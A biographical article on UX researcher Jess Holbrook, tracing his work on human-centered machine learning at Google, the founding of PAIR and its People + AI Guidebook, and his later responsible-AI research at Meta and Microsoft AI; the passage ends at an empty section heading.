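# Jess Holbrook: human-centered AI at Google, Meta and Microsoft

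## From social psychology to machine learning at Google (to mid-2017)

Jess Holbrook is a user experience researcher who has worked on AI products since about 2014. He leads user experience research at Microsoft AI and earlier held research posts at Google and Meta, according to his biography in the University of Washington's *UX Speaker Series* (2026). At Google he helped found People + AI Research (PAIR), a group that studies how people interact with AI. Google Design's *AI and Design* lists him among the creators of the group's *People + AI Guidebook*, a free guide for product designers.

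User experience (UX) researchers study what people need from a product and how they use it, through interviews, observation, surveys and tests of early versions. This work is harder for products built with machine learning (ML), which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. In ordinary software, a designer can decide in advance what happens when someone presses a button. An ML product may respond differently to each user, and some of its responses will be wrong. Someone has to find out which mistakes people will tolerate and how they will interpret a system whose rules they cannot see.

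Holbrook took up that work at Google when few UX researchers were doing it. *From Research to UX Practice* (2025), a University of Washington dissertation, examines the trouble UX practitioners still have in understanding AI models and in keeping users in mind when evaluating those models.

### From Oregon to Google's machine intelligence group

Holbrook has a bachelor's degree in psychology from the University of Washington and a doctorate in psychology from the University of Oregon, where he studied how people interpret others' behavior. Some of that research led to *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?* (Malle and Holbrook, 2012), a journal article he published with the psychologist Bertram Malle after moving to Microsoft. It examines what an observer infers first on seeing someone act: whether the act was intentional, what the person wanted, what the person believed, or what the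 person's personality was like. Earlier studies had mostly tested one of these inferences at a time.

In the first of their five studies, 36 students read short descriptions of behavior for five seconds each. A cue word such as GOAL? or PERSONALITY? then appeared, and the students pressed a key to say whether they had made that inference. Later studies used video. Across all five, people inferred intention and desire most readily and quickly, belief more slowly, and personality last. When researchers chose behavior because it suggested a trait, personality inferences were much more common, though still no faster than the others. The findings went against a long-standing view in social psychology that people leap to judgments of character.

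This account of Holbrook's move from the laboratory to technology companies relies mainly on what he said in two interviews. They are a 2025 episode of the podcast Awkward Silences, *UX Lessons from a Decade Researching AI with Jess Holbrook of Microsoft*, and a 2026 conversation with the newsletter writer Kursat, *AI as a Senior Hire, Not an Intern*.

During graduate school he took a summer internship at a startup in Eugene, Oregon, which told him to redesign the web page where it sold advertising. He did not know how to code, so he disabled lines one at a time and watched what moved on the screen. Back at the university he told his adviser that he liked psychology, technology and art. The adviser suggested user research and sent him to Sarah Douglas, a professor of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Holbrook calls his qualification in the field a degree in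 the podcast and a minor in the later interview. The minor is more likely, since his university biography lists only the two psychology degrees.

He then applied for about 50 jobs and got one, as a contractor in Microsoft's hardware division. He later became a permanent employee and worked on Windows and Internet Explorer, spending about five years in the Windows group by his own account. At Amazon, he studied why the shopping site was doing poorly in Japan and China, and whether it was worth building design systems, the shared libraries of interface parts that large companies maintain. He joined Google's cloud division around 2013. Before the interview, he had tried its beginners' project and found it terrible, which he took as a sign that he would have plenty to do.

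About a year and a half later, he moved to machine intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an engineer new to Google, had given a talk on deep learning, the kind of ML behind most recent progress in AI, and Holbrook asked to join his team. Holbrook dates the move to 2014. That fits To the Best of Our Knowledge's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, which places Agüera y Arcas at Microsoft until December 2013 and then in charge of a group at Google's Seattle office that worked on running ML directly on devices.

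Holbrook has given two sizes for his new group. On the podcast, he said it was Agüera y Arcas, "10 engineers and me." He told Kursat it was a Machine Intelligence group of about 300 people in which, as far as he knew, he was the first UX specialist. The smaller figure probably refers to Agüera y Arcas's own team and the larger one to the organization around it, though Holbrook does not say so in either interview.

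Colleagues thought the move odd. Cloud was growing fast and was the obvious career choice, while machine intelligence had no UX staff. For a while, the only meetings Holbrook had to attend were those of the research scientists, who spent them going through new AI papers. He told Awkward Silences that this gave him the habit of reading the technical literature, which he has kept up, although he is not a computer scientist.

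### Seven points for designers

Other UX staff soon arrived. One of Holbrook's closest collaborators was Josh Lovejoy, a designer who later led design for Google's work on fairness in ML. The two prepared material to teach UX staff across the company about ML under the name human-centered machine learning (HCML), which meant starting an ML product from a human need and testing it with people throughout. By 2017 Holbrook was a UX manager and, according to Google Design's *Design Is [Smart]*, also led UX for AIY Projects, Google's do-it-yourself AI kits.

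That year he and Lovejoy published "Human-Centered Machine Learning", an article with seven pieces of advice for designers. IoT For All also published the text, under the title *Human-Centered Design for Machine Learning*. Lovejoy and Holbrook based the advice on their experience working with Google teams, including what they call a healthy dose of trial and error. They do not compare teams that followed the advice with teams that did not.

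They begin by warning that many companies were choosing ML first and looking for a use afterwards, which risked building "a very powerful system to address a very small" problem, or one that did not exist. No algorithm would find the problem for them, so designers still had to interview people, spend time with them, and read support tickets and usage logs.

A real need does not always call for ML. The article gives the example of Gmail, which reminds people about forgotten attachments by looking for words such as "attached" in the message. An ML system would probably catch more cases, but it would cost far more to build, and the simple rule works well. To help teams decide whether they needed ML, Lovejoy and Holbrook had them imagine a human expert doing the job in place of the software. Teams considered how the expert would do it today, what they would tell the expert afterwards to improve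 the next attempt, and which assumptions the user would want the expert to make. The answers show what people will expect of the product before anyone has built it.

The team then places its ideas on a chart with two axes, one for the effect on users and one for how much ML would improve the idea. Members vote on the positions, and the ideas that score high on both come first. The voting is the weak point, because members are guessing at the effect on users and may overrate ML's contribution if they are excited about it. Lovejoy and Holbrook want engineers present to say what the technology can do, but this helps only with judging ML's contribution.

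Google's 2019 Guidebook repeated the question of whether to use ML at all. The question also comes first in the list of five practices in GroupLens' *Towards Practices for Human Centered Machine Learning*, a summary of a later academic article. That list also includes considering more than a single "user" of the system, a practice with no real counterpart in the 2017 article. Lovejoy and Holbrook write mostly about the person holding the device, although someone whom the device photographs, sorts or judges can be affected just as much.

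#### Testing a product that does not exist yet

A team designing an app that recommends films would learn little from a mock-up with invented recommendations, because the app's value lies in knowing the particular viewer. If the team waits for a working model, it may be too late to change the design. Lovejoy and Holbrook suggest two ways around this.

The simpler approach is to have participants bring their own material, such as photos, contact lists or film recommendations they have received. The researcher can then use things participants care about to simulate correct and incorrect responses, and ask them why they think the system made each choice. The team must tell participants how it will use their data and when it will delete the data.

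The other way is a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants believe they are using an automatic system while a member of the team secretly produces its responses. This is easiest with chat, where a colleague types the answers. The method had gone out of fashion over the previous two decades, but Lovejoy and Holbrook wanted to revive it because it lets researchers watch how people adapt to what they think is an AI. Participants form a mental model of how the system works, which may be wrong, and change their behavior to suit it. Holbrook's earlier research had also been about what people infer from behavior they observe, though there they were observing a person.

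However, a hidden human is an imperfect stand-in for an ML system, because people make different mistakes and the system can fail in ways that no colleague would think to imitate. Staging errors helps if the team has some idea of which errors the real system will make.

#### Choosing which errors to make

An ML system that sorts things into two groups can correctly find something, correctly leave something out, raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss something it should have found (a false negative). The table of these four outcomes is called a confusion matrix. Lovejoy and Holbrook argue that the two errors may count the same in the software's score but matter very differently to people. In their example, a system separates trolls from ordinary users. A person wrongly labeled a troll may be deeply offended, but a troll who passes as a person has little reason to complain.

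Designers therefore have to choose between precision, the share of returned results that are right, and recall, the share of all the right results that are returned. The article gives the example of a search for "playground" in Google Photos, which brings up some pictures of children playing elsewhere because Google had favored recall.

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Say that a photo library contains 100 playground pictures, and that the search can run at either of two settings:

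| Setting | Right photos returned | Wrong photos returned | Playground photos missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| Strict | 60 | 3 | 40 | 95% | 60% |

At the broad setting, precision is 90 divided by the 120 photos returned, and recall is 90 divided by the 100 playground photos in the library. At the strict setting, precision is 60 divided by 63, and recall is 60 divided by 100.

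The broad setting is better for a parent looking for a photo of one afternoon they remember. Skipping 30 wrong pictures takes a few seconds, but the strict setting hides 40 of the right ones, and the parent may conclude that the photo is gone. If the app prints an album without asking, the strict setting is better, because 30 pictures of strangers' birthday parties would ruin the album and few people would notice which playground pictures were missing.

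The balance can be calculated from how bad each missed photo (*m*) and each wrong one (*w*) is for the user. The total harm is 10*m* + 30*w* with the broad setting and 40*m* + 3*w* with the strict one. The broad setting is better when 27*w* is less than 30*m*, that is, when a wrong photo is less than about 1.1 times as bad as a missed one. Finding *m* and *w* for real people takes UX research, and their values change with the task even when the model stays the same.

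Google's *Machine Learning's Triangle of Error*, an essay for general readers, makes the same choice between errors depend on the kind of fairness the designer wants.

#### After release

ML products can keep changing after release. Users respond to the results, their responses alter later results, and those change how people use the product. Lovejoy and Holbrook call this co-learning and give the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, whose word predictions improve as people accept them. But users can also invent rules that the system does not follow, which Lovejoy and Holbrook call "conspiracy theories", and get frustrated when they try to use those rules to control the product.

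They propose designing feedback that is easy to give and has a visible effect. The Google app, for example, occasionally asked whether a card of information was useful. They also recommend longer-term research, in which teams track accuracy as the number of users grows and sit with people to see how their understanding changes. Teams need to do both because accuracy can rise for different reasons. A keyboard may be predicting its owner's words better, or the owner may have started to write what it suggests.

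Studies of this length remain uncommon. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) argues for them, noting that many papers at UIST, a leading conference on user interfaces, still rely on technical evaluations or isolated user studies.

#### Labels and engineers

Designers usually specify in drawings what a product should look like and do. They can specify much less with ML, and Lovejoy and Holbrook argue that labels partly replace the drawings. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "cat" or "not cat" on a photo. Labeling cats is easy, but whether a reader will find an article interesting is a matter of opinion, and choosing labels badly for a large set of examples is an expensive mistake.

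They therefore recommend approaching the labels in stages. The team writes down its assumptions in a fixed form that states which users, in which situation, will prefer one thing over another. It tests these assumptions with the roughest prototype that will do. It also hires a few subject experts, whom Google called content specialists. These specialists select examples from real users' data for a second, more polished test, in which participants again believe they are using an AI. The specialists wait until after this test to produce a broad set of model examples, which guides the large-scale collection and labeling of data.

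The last piece of advice is about working with engineers. Training a model involved more guesswork and imagination than most designers expected, and a designer who prescribed a solution too early could narrow what the engineers tried. Lovejoy and Holbrook suggest showing engineers stories, prototypes and clips from user research, and bringing them into design workshops early. This is the vaguest part of the article, with advice on getting along with engineers but little on what to do when the two sides disagree.

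### Google Clips

The fullest example of these ideas in practice is Google Clips, a small camera that automatically selected when to record. Lovejoy wrote the published account, Google Design's *The UX of AI*, which describes three years of work on the camera, so its details should not be credited to Holbrook.

The need came from parents, who took many bursts of phone pictures that they never looked at again and watched their children's early years through a screen. A camera that took pictures by itself would let them put the phone down and appear in the photos too. But people never sorted their pictures, so the team had no labels showing which ones they valued.

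Lovejoy traces the human-expert exercise to this problem. The team reasoned that an AI could not do a task that no human could do, and that a skilled person's methods would show what data to collect. The first assumption has not held up for AI in general, but it was sensible for Clips, since somebody had to supply the examples. Lovejoy first thought of wedding photographers and placed a vague job advertisement because the project was secret. He ended up with a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine arts photographer. Together they gathered footage from members of the team and tried to work out what makes a moment memorable.

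The team's first attempts to train the model were far too ambitious, and Lovejoy compares them to teaching a two-year-old English from Shakespeare. The team assumed that if it showed the model beautiful and interesting footage, the model would learn to find more. Its members talked about dramatic lighting, depth of field and storytelling, but the model had none of the common sense that people bring to such examples.

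So they went back to basics and taught the model to ignore a hand over the lens, the inside of a purse, blur and sudden movement. This saved energy and raised the quality of what remained. The examples also had to be consistent from frame to frame. In one clip, Lovejoy's son was in the picture and in focus only about five percent of the time, so it was a poor example of how to follow a subject. To stop the camera from recording the same scene all afternoon, the team had it look for variety in time, color and the people present.

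The team corrected the interface in a similar way. Early designs borrowed from science fiction films and survived testing partly because participants saw fake pictures that meant nothing to them. The team later added a viewfinder and an ordinary capture button. It also chose to show users more clips than it thought worth keeping. In the terms of the 2017 article, this favored recall over precision, and it also helped people learn what the camera was meant to capture as they deleted clips they did not want. Lovejoy concluded that testing with a person's real content and a fake model is far more useful than testing with a real model.

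Lovejoy observes that someone who smiles or poses for a photographer gives a kind of consent, and an automatic camera removes that moment. Clips relied instead on familiarity, measured by how long and how regularly a face had been in view. Everything stayed on the camera until the owner chose to save it. These measures protect the owner well but give a visiting friend no say in being recorded.

Google began selling Clips in January 2018 and dropped it in October 2019, even though the team had started from a need, hired experts and tested with real pictures. The price of $249 for a second camera may have been one reason. Lovejoy's account dates from the camera's early days and includes no figures on how many owners kept using it.

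## Founding PAIR and creating the People + AI Guidebook (2017–2021)

On July 10, 2017, while Lovejoy's team was still working on Clips, Google announced PAIR. In *PAIR*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas (2017) set out the group's work for three audiences. Engineers and researchers needed better tools and teaching materials for building and understanding ML systems. PAIR would also look for ways to support professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians as they started to use AI. For everyday users, the group would study how to make ML inclusive and whether design could lead to new uses for it.

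Wattenberg and Viégas were researchers at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. They argued that ML engineers have to debug data as well as code. PAIR's first tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, display the data a model learns from so that engineers can see where the data falls short. Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017) reported that PAIR had 12 full-time staff, who would work with two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT. The announcement also promised guidelines for designing AI interfaces, which PAIR delivered two years later in the Guidebook.

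### Who founded PAIR

Wattenberg and Viégas signed the announcement, and Engadget named them as the group's leaders. Neither text mentions Holbrook. But a Google Design biography says he co-led PAIR, the podcast Product Impact Pod calls him "a founder and lead", and Kursat writes that he started it with Wattenberg and Viégas.

These accounts are compatible if Wattenberg and Viégas headed the group and Holbrook led its UX side. The announcement refers readers to a post on HCML, the approach that he and Lovejoy had been teaching at Google, so their ideas were part of PAIR from the start. Google supports the claim that he was one of the leads. The claim that he was a founder is plausible, but it appears in profiles from years later, which probably draw on his own account, and nothing published at the launch confirms it.

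### The September 2017 talk

PAIR held a conference at Google that September, where Holbrook spoke about human-centered ML. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Jess Holbrook* is a set of notes the writer David Weinberger typed during the talk. Weinberger warns that he paraphrased and left things out, so the notes are a better guide to Holbrook's points than to his wording.

Holbrook began with the habit that his article with Lovejoy had warned against, building first and looking for a use afterwards, which ends in the launch of "The world's first smart X." He then compared this and other habits of the time with what he wanted to see:

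| ML as people practised it | Human-centered ML |
|---|---|
| Start with data and look for a use | Start with a problem, such as diagnosing plant diseases, and gather suitable data |
| Discover bias after it has done harm, as with software that predicted reoffending | Inspect the data for bias beforehand |
| A model adapts a product to its user, as phone keyboards do | Users adapt the model, like the man who trained a detector to recognize his pet raccoon |
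| Collect everyone's data in one place | Train on data that stays spread across many devices (federated learning), which protects privacy |
| A small group of ML experts builds everything | Experts in other fields build things too |
| Train and test narrowly | Judge a system by how it changes people's lives, for example by helping blind people recognize objects |
| Run ML once and take what comes out | Combine ML with teaching, as when a person draws something and the software offers variations |

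Unlike the seven-point article, the talk dealt with people other than a product's user, such as defendants whom court software labels as likely to reoffend. Holbrook also asked who gets to build AI, and illustrated the question with a photograph of ML experts who were all white men.

The right-hand column mixes design methods, engineering techniques and hopes. A company could use an engineering technique such as federated learning for a product that nobody needs. Holbrook acknowledged that the field was only starting to work these things out.

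### Writing the Guidebook

PAIR published the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) on May 8, 2019, for UX professionals and product managers. The Guidebook lists PAIR as its author and drew on academic research and input from more than a hundred people, including Google product teams and outside experts. Google Design describes Holbrook as "one of the creators", not as the lead author, and the speaker biography for PAIR designer Gabe Clapper's online talk, *Creating people-centered AI experiences, with Google's People + AI Guidebook*, lists Clapper as a co-author.

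Holbrook explained his aims in a 2019 Google Design roundtable with Rachel Been, the creative director of Google's Material Design system, and Öznur Özkurt, a design manager at DeepMind Health. He described the Guidebook as version 1.0, and he wanted designers to read it in the morning and change how they worked that afternoon. He thought practical guidance could connect the existing debates about AI's ethics and business uses with the tools that others were releasing. He wanted Google to share its knowledge rather than be the only expert, teaching "the next thousand experts", who would then teach the next ten thousand.

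Özkurt was more cautious about that afternoon, saying that the Guidebook was "not a sticker sheet" and that designers would have to translate its principles into their own jobs.

The six chapters follow the development of a product, and each comes with a worksheet. In the 2021 text, PAIR illustrates much of the advice with RUN, an imaginary app that recommends running routes. One user wants variety to avoid getting bored and giving up, and another wants to be ready for a 10-kilometer race in six months.

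#### Automating or augmenting

The first chapter, "User Needs + Defining Success", begins with a question from the 2017 article, whether a problem needs AI at all. AI is good at recommending different films to different people, but it is a poor choice for placing a Home button, which people need to find in the same place every time.

If AI is worth using, the team decides whether to automate a task or augment a person's ability to do it. Google PAIR recommends automation for tasks that people lack the skill to do, or that are boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous. Ideally, the people who do the task now agree on the right way to do it. Augmentation is better if people enjoy the task, feel responsible for the outcome, face high stakes, or know what they want but cannot easily put it into words.

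Whether people want a task automated can depend on the occasion. In one of PAIR's examples, someone uses a rice cooker's automatic setting on a busy weekday but makes sushi rice by hand at the weekend. A runner might likewise accept any route before work but enjoy planning a long one on Sunday. To learn what people want automated, PAIR suggests asking them which parts of a task they would hand to a human assistant, much as Lovejoy and Holbrook had teams imagine a human expert.

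The criteria can also conflict. Dangerous work usually has high stakes, so the danger is a reason to automate it while the stakes are a reason to keep a person in charge. The choice is easy in PAIR's example of a gas leak, because a sensor plainly detects gas better than a person can by smell. It is harder in the example of pilots, who often want or have to stay in control. PAIR recommends that people should almost always be able to preview, edit or undo what the software does, which works well for a running route but less well for actions that finish before a person can react.

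#### Defining success

A model's reward function is the formula that separates its right predictions from its wrong ones, and so determines what the model is trained to optimize. PAIR wants designers, product managers and engineers to choose it together. In RUN, they have to weigh suggesting runs the user does not want against leaving out runs the user would have liked.

PAIR also considers how the choice between precision and recall affects users over time. A team that rewards a model for getting people to share things may be pleased at first, but its users may later be overwhelmed by notifications. PAIR therefore tells teams to imagine a user's hundredth or thousandth day with the product, and to ask what would happen to users, their families and society if the model achieved its goal perfectly.

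Suppose RUN's developers reward the model whenever someone completes a suggested run. The model could learn to suggest short, familiar loops, because people finish those. Completions would rise, but the user preparing for a race would never run far enough, and the user who wanted variety would get bored.

PAIR also recommends agreeing in advance on what will count as a problem. If RUN's users reject more than 20% of its routes and playlists on average, the team checks the model. If they open the app often but complete only 25% of their runs, the team talks to them and may send fewer notifications. PAIR discusses these product measurements under the same heading as the reward function, though separating them would have been clearer. A team that builds on someone else's model usually cannot change its reward function, but it can still set thresholds like these.

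Choosing a reward is often harder than it is for a running app. Weinberger, who had become PAIR's writer-in-residence, gives a harder case in an essay for Google PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* (2019). A lender wants software to pick the hundred best mortgage applicants. "Best" could mean the likeliest to repay or the most profitable, or the lender might accept more risk on small loans to help poorer families buy a first home. The lender must also decide what counts as fair. If women make up 30% of applicants and get 10% of the loans, some people will accept the result as long as the software ignored gender. Others will want women to get about 30% of the loans, or will want the software to make mistakes equally often for men and women. The lender has to settle these questions precisely because training requires an exact target.

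The second chapter, on data, has the team work out what information the model needs, check it for bias, and consider the people who will label it and the tools they will use. The third, on mental models, has the team find out what users already expect, describe the product's benefits instead of its technology, and prepare users for a product that will change as they use it. The worksheet for Google PAIR's *Mental Models* allows about an hour to write an introductory message and test whether people understand cause and effect.

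#### Calibrating trust

The fourth chapter, Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, aims for calibrated trust, which means users know when to accept a prediction and when to use their own judgment. Some people distrust software that works well, and others rely on it for things it cannot do, so the right amount of trust may be less than users start with.

If someone plans an evening run, the running app RUN could display "Be careful on your evening run." PAIR prefers a message explaining that it is after 6 p.m. and that the recommendations do not include data on street lights, so the runner knows what to check. Similarly, a runner recovering from an injury needs to know that a route is flat and even and has a slow pace, and should be able to edit it. If the app says only that it has adjusted the route for recovery, the runner cannot judge whether the route is suitable.

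Trust also develops over time. PAIR suggests that RUN first show new users routes from the local parks department, which they may already trust. After someone has met a goal of 20 minutes on easy routes every day for several months, the app could offer harder ones.

PAIR's recommendation to automate more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low" fits badly with the rest of this advice. High trust may be misplaced, which is the problem the chapter is meant to solve. A runner may trust the app only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

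Even a model's developers often can't say exactly why it made a prediction. PAIR recommends explaining only what affects the user's trust and decisions. Özkurt gave an example at the roundtable. Her team had expected to show clinicians how its algorithms for eye disease worked, but found that people could trust a result without understanding the calculation. Outlining the signs of disease that the software had found in the scan helped.

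#### Failing gracefully

The fifth chapter, on feedback and control, advises teams to ask for feedback that can improve the model, tell users when it will take effect, and let them decline to give it. Users can give feedback explicitly, for instance by rating a route, or implicitly through what they do.

*Errors + Graceful Failure*, the sixth chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook, explains that what counts as an error depends partly on what the user expected. A recommender that is useful 60% of the time may seem a success to one person and a failure to another. The chapter pays particular attention to context errors, in which the software works as intended but rests on a wrong assumption about what the user wants at that moment. For example, if the running app RUN detects that someone has arrived where their next run is scheduled, it could start the timer automatically. PAIR suggests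 asking first, since the person might be there for another reason.

When the software cannot do something, it should offer a way forward. An empty music page in RUN could show "No playlists yet", but asking the user for three songs to build a playlist from is more helpful. Handing over control is sometimes best, provided the user knows what is happening and what to do next. A navigation app that stops giving directions in rush-hour traffic leaves a driver in an unfamiliar place worse off.

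User feedback will not catch every error. Someone who believes a wrong search result has no reason to report it, so PAIR tells teams to test for such errors themselves. Explanations can also help people exploit a system. If an email service explained why its filter missed each piece of spam, spammers would learn how to get past it.

### Later editions

PAIR updated the Guidebook on May 18, 2021. Google reported in a tutorial on the new edition, *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, that over a quarter of a million people had used the first. PAIR revised the six chapters and added short design patterns, case studies, new exercises and a workshop kit. Readers could also start from one of seven questions, such as how to explain an AI system to users, and go straight to the relevant advice.

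The 2021 edition is probably no longer the current one. *People-centered AI*, a session at Google's 2024 developer conference, offered advice on generative AI from the "recently updated" Guidebook. *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), an entry in the online collection Design Principles FTW, credits the Guidebook with five principles that do not match the six chapters. They cover user autonomy, real-world behavior, safety, feedback, and keeping the parts of work and play that people enjoy. PAIR also keeps the 2019 and 2021 editions at separate web addresses, as one would expect if a newer version had replaced them.

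### How product teams used it

For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used the Guidebook, mostly designers, UX researchers and product managers. They came from 23 product teams at 14 organizations, and 16 of them worked at Google. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to describe a recent project that used the Guidebook.

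PAIR carried out the study itself, and Wattenberg and Viégas are among its authors. Two authors had helped develop the Guidebook, although they did not conduct the interviews. Google's legal department reviewed the paper and approved its submission. Everyone interviewed had already used the Guidebook, so the study provides little evidence about people who looked at it and gave up. It also did not measure whether products improved. Participants often thought theirs had, but several found this hard to measure.

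The interviews support Holbrook's hope that readers would teach others. One participant gave a talk based on the Guidebook to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and others built internal courses around it. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own AI design resources and used the Guidebook as a benchmark. The Guidebook also gave designers authority. When data scientists asked one UX researcher how far an interview study's findings could be generalized, the researcher could cite the Guidebook as well as the academic literature.

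Özkurt's caution also proved justified. Participants liked the examples but wanted ones from their own field, and one who worked on medical diagnosis needed examples from medical imaging. People referred most to the chapter on explanations and trust, and least to the one on data, because most of them worked with models that someone else had trained. Many discovered problems only in testing or after launch, when changes were expensive.

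The first chapter helped some teams question what they were building. A product manager described data scientists who were trying to predict when a search had loaded its last relevant result. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results.

But participants' main criticism was that the Guidebook gave them little help in finding a good problem to solve. One said it "really focuses on optimizing a design you already have". Another said product managers did not even know how to ask a data scientist whether ML could solve a problem. PAIR's 2021 *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide* does include activities for finding opportunities, but some teams still had to make their own aids, such as lists of what AI could do (discover, recommend, predict, automate) with examples of how each ability might help a customer. One researcher said such a list had made brainstorming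 more focused.

This complicates the advice to start with people, which Holbrook called "evergreen" at the roundtable. One UX researcher had tried asking users where they wanted machine intelligence, without success. Several teams instead started with both user needs and their existing models or data, and looked for a match. Starting from users alone can fail if nobody on the team knows what the technology makes possible.

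Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, also from 2019, are short instructions such as "make clear why the system did what it did", while PAIR spends whole chapters explaining the ideas behind its advice. A designer can check a finished screen against Microsoft's list more quickly, but someone new to AI will learn more from the Guidebook. Yildirim and colleagues consider industry guidelines, including both of these, underdeveloped on fairness and bias. They also cite earlier research showing that such guidelines help mostly with later work such as prototyping, so PAIR's was not the only guidance with a gap at the start of the design process.

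The newer principles that Design Principles FTW published in 2025 partly fill this gap. Under these principles, teams should learn when people are willing to delegate a task, how they want to control the AI, and when to leave the task entirely to people. The principles also include a warning that AI does not always make work more efficient, cheaper or more enjoyable. They are more useful for deciding how much of a task to give to AI than for finding the task. To find it, designers also need to know what a model can do, which is part of the problem that *From Research to UX Practice* examines.

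## Meta and the return to Microsoft: views on responsible AI (to 2025)

Holbrook's last job at Google was leading the UX team for responsible AI, technology companies' term for their work on fairness, transparency, privacy and harm in AI products. He then ran user research in the same field at Meta. After that he took over Meta's user research on generative AI because he wanted to get closer to products again. He gave this account to Awkward Silences, and published biographies support the Meta part of it.

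The date of Holbrook's move to Meta is uncertain. He was at Google in 2019, when he took part in the roundtable on the Guidebook. By February 26, 2024, he was Meta's director of UX research for AI, according to the episode list for TuneIn's *The UX Research Rundown*. Neither The Org's *Jess Holbrook* nor his University of Washington biography gives a more precise date. The Org credits him with work on data transparency and community engagement at Meta, but no Meta publication from these years seems to name him, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular Meta product or study.

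In June 2022, Meta moved much of its centralized AI effort into product teams and its Responsible AI team into its Social Impact team, according to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022). Holbrook may not have joined by then. When he later recruited for the generative AI group, applicants often told him they were excited to work on generative AI. He joked that they would end up doing so wherever they went in the company.

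The Org dates his start at Microsoft AI to July 2024. A podcast episode released on July 18, Design of AI's *Researching & building responsible AI within tech's biggest platforms* (2024), already introduced him as the division's head of UX research. Microsoft had created the division that March to run its consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant. Holbrook had too few researchers for all the projects, so he asked his colleagues to agree on the most important ones. He assigned researchers to those and none to the rest, which led to some tough conversations. He thought spreading people thinly would only have delayed the argument and caused a year or two of pain.

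### Fairness, risk and trust

At Google, Holbrook and his colleagues had called their work human-centered AI. He told Awkward Silences that responsible AI "absorbed" that work as it gained momentum. The two overlap, but a human-centered project starts with what someone needs, while responsible AI work pays more attention to whom a product could hurt, and a product could be fair, private and well documented without being useful to anyone.

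Holbrook also recalled a one-day workshop on fairness in machine learning from his time at Google, the first on the subject that he knows of. He now thinks he was naive, because he and some others expected to solve fairness "next quarter" and move on.

The lending problem in Weinberger's essay for PAIR helps explain why they could not. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and that 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. Even software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the men and 60% of the women, so improving the software cannot make the rates equal. To approve 70% of each, the lender would have to refuse ten men who would have repaid and lend to ten women who would not.

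Holbrook says attitudes to risk have changed too. Companies once wanted to predict every possible harm before a launch, but now they try to find and reduce as many as they can, then weigh the rest against the benefits. They may decide not to launch, since he thinks AI's potential risks are often bigger than its rewards, which he calls "a bad trade".

He offers no method for this weighing. It is hard to do honestly, because the company collects the revenue while other people may suffer the harm. Competition makes it harder. Holbrook says that ChatGPT "broke us out of stasis" and set off a sprint to dominate the next technology platform. A company in that sprint has a strong incentive to overrate the benefits and to stop looking for risks too soon.

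In their summary of the 2024 episode, the hosts of Design of AI write that Holbrook challenges organizations to build values into their products "unwaveringly and without vagueness". Firm values could limit the weighing by ruling out some harms whatever the benefit. For this to work, a company would need to name those harms before it knew how much money a launch could make.

The hosts also report his view that the last thing a company should want is a user who trusts its product too much. Their summary does not include his reason, but the Guidebook's warning about misplaced trust is a likely one. Too much trust can also make a product look better than it is by the usual measurements, because someone who believes everything a chatbot tells them may use it often and rate it highly until they act on a bad answer.

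### Augmentation, assistance and automation

Holbrook told Awkward Silences that an AI product can take one of three approaches, and he sees a place for all of them. Augmentation extends a person's abilities. Assistance does a task for someone without making them more capable. Automation takes the task away, as a dishwasher does.

Suppose someone owes money on two credit cards, at 24% and 12% annual interest, and has an extra $100 to put toward the debt. An augmenting tool would help them compare the cards and see that the $100 would save about $24 a year in interest on the first card but only $12 on the second. They would make the plan themselves and could make the next one without the tool. An assistant would draw up the plan on request and wait for approval. Automated software would move the money whenever there was some to spare.

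The debt falls equally fast either way. But if something changes, such as losing a job, someone who has learned to compare debts can make a new plan, while someone with automated payments may not notice that the money is still leaving their account.

The Guidebook had offered a choice between automation and augmentation. Treating assistance separately is useful, because a tool can leave people in control and still teach them nothing. But Holbrook defines augmentation inconsistently. When describing it as a direction a team might choose, he said people would learn from the tool and always be able to do the task by themselves. Elsewhere in the interview, he said augmentation included compensating for people's natural limitations. Software that describes photographs to a blind person compensates for a limitation, but it does not enable them to do the task without the software.

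He is most insistent that companies should not automate work that gives people their identity, dignity or sense of worth. A large slide in one of his talks reads "people don't hate work". He complained about products that promise people they will never have to write poems again, since he enjoyed writing poems and didn't see it as a problem. At Google he considered for a time changing "human-centered AI" to "dignity-centered AI", because he saw dignity as the basis for almost everything else in the field.

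Dignity is a reason for a team not to automate a task, even when software could do it well. The idea is harder to apply when one person buys the software and another does the work. A publisher may be delighted with a translation program that takes away work its translators were proud of, and a team that interviewed only the publisher would not learn what the translators had lost.

Holbrook still expects a great deal of automation. He cites an old idea from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, that people make work robotic and are then shocked when robots take it over. He thinks that if an employer has broken a job into small, repeatable steps that need no imagination or judgment, workers should expect those steps to be automated. This explanation doesn't cover his own example of poetry, which software can write even though nobody had to make it routine first.

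He made a broader prediction in a 2025 conference session that Dovetail published as *Fireside Chat with Microsoft AI's Jess Holbrook*. He said that automation eventually reaches some tasks in every role, and that people then combine the remaining tasks into new jobs. For example, a researcher might take on part of a product manager's work. He told Awkward Silences that work would shift to something else, and that such shifts had generally been for the better. Even if he is right about work as a whole, the people who lose the old tasks may not get the new jobs.

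### Hardship instead of trip planning

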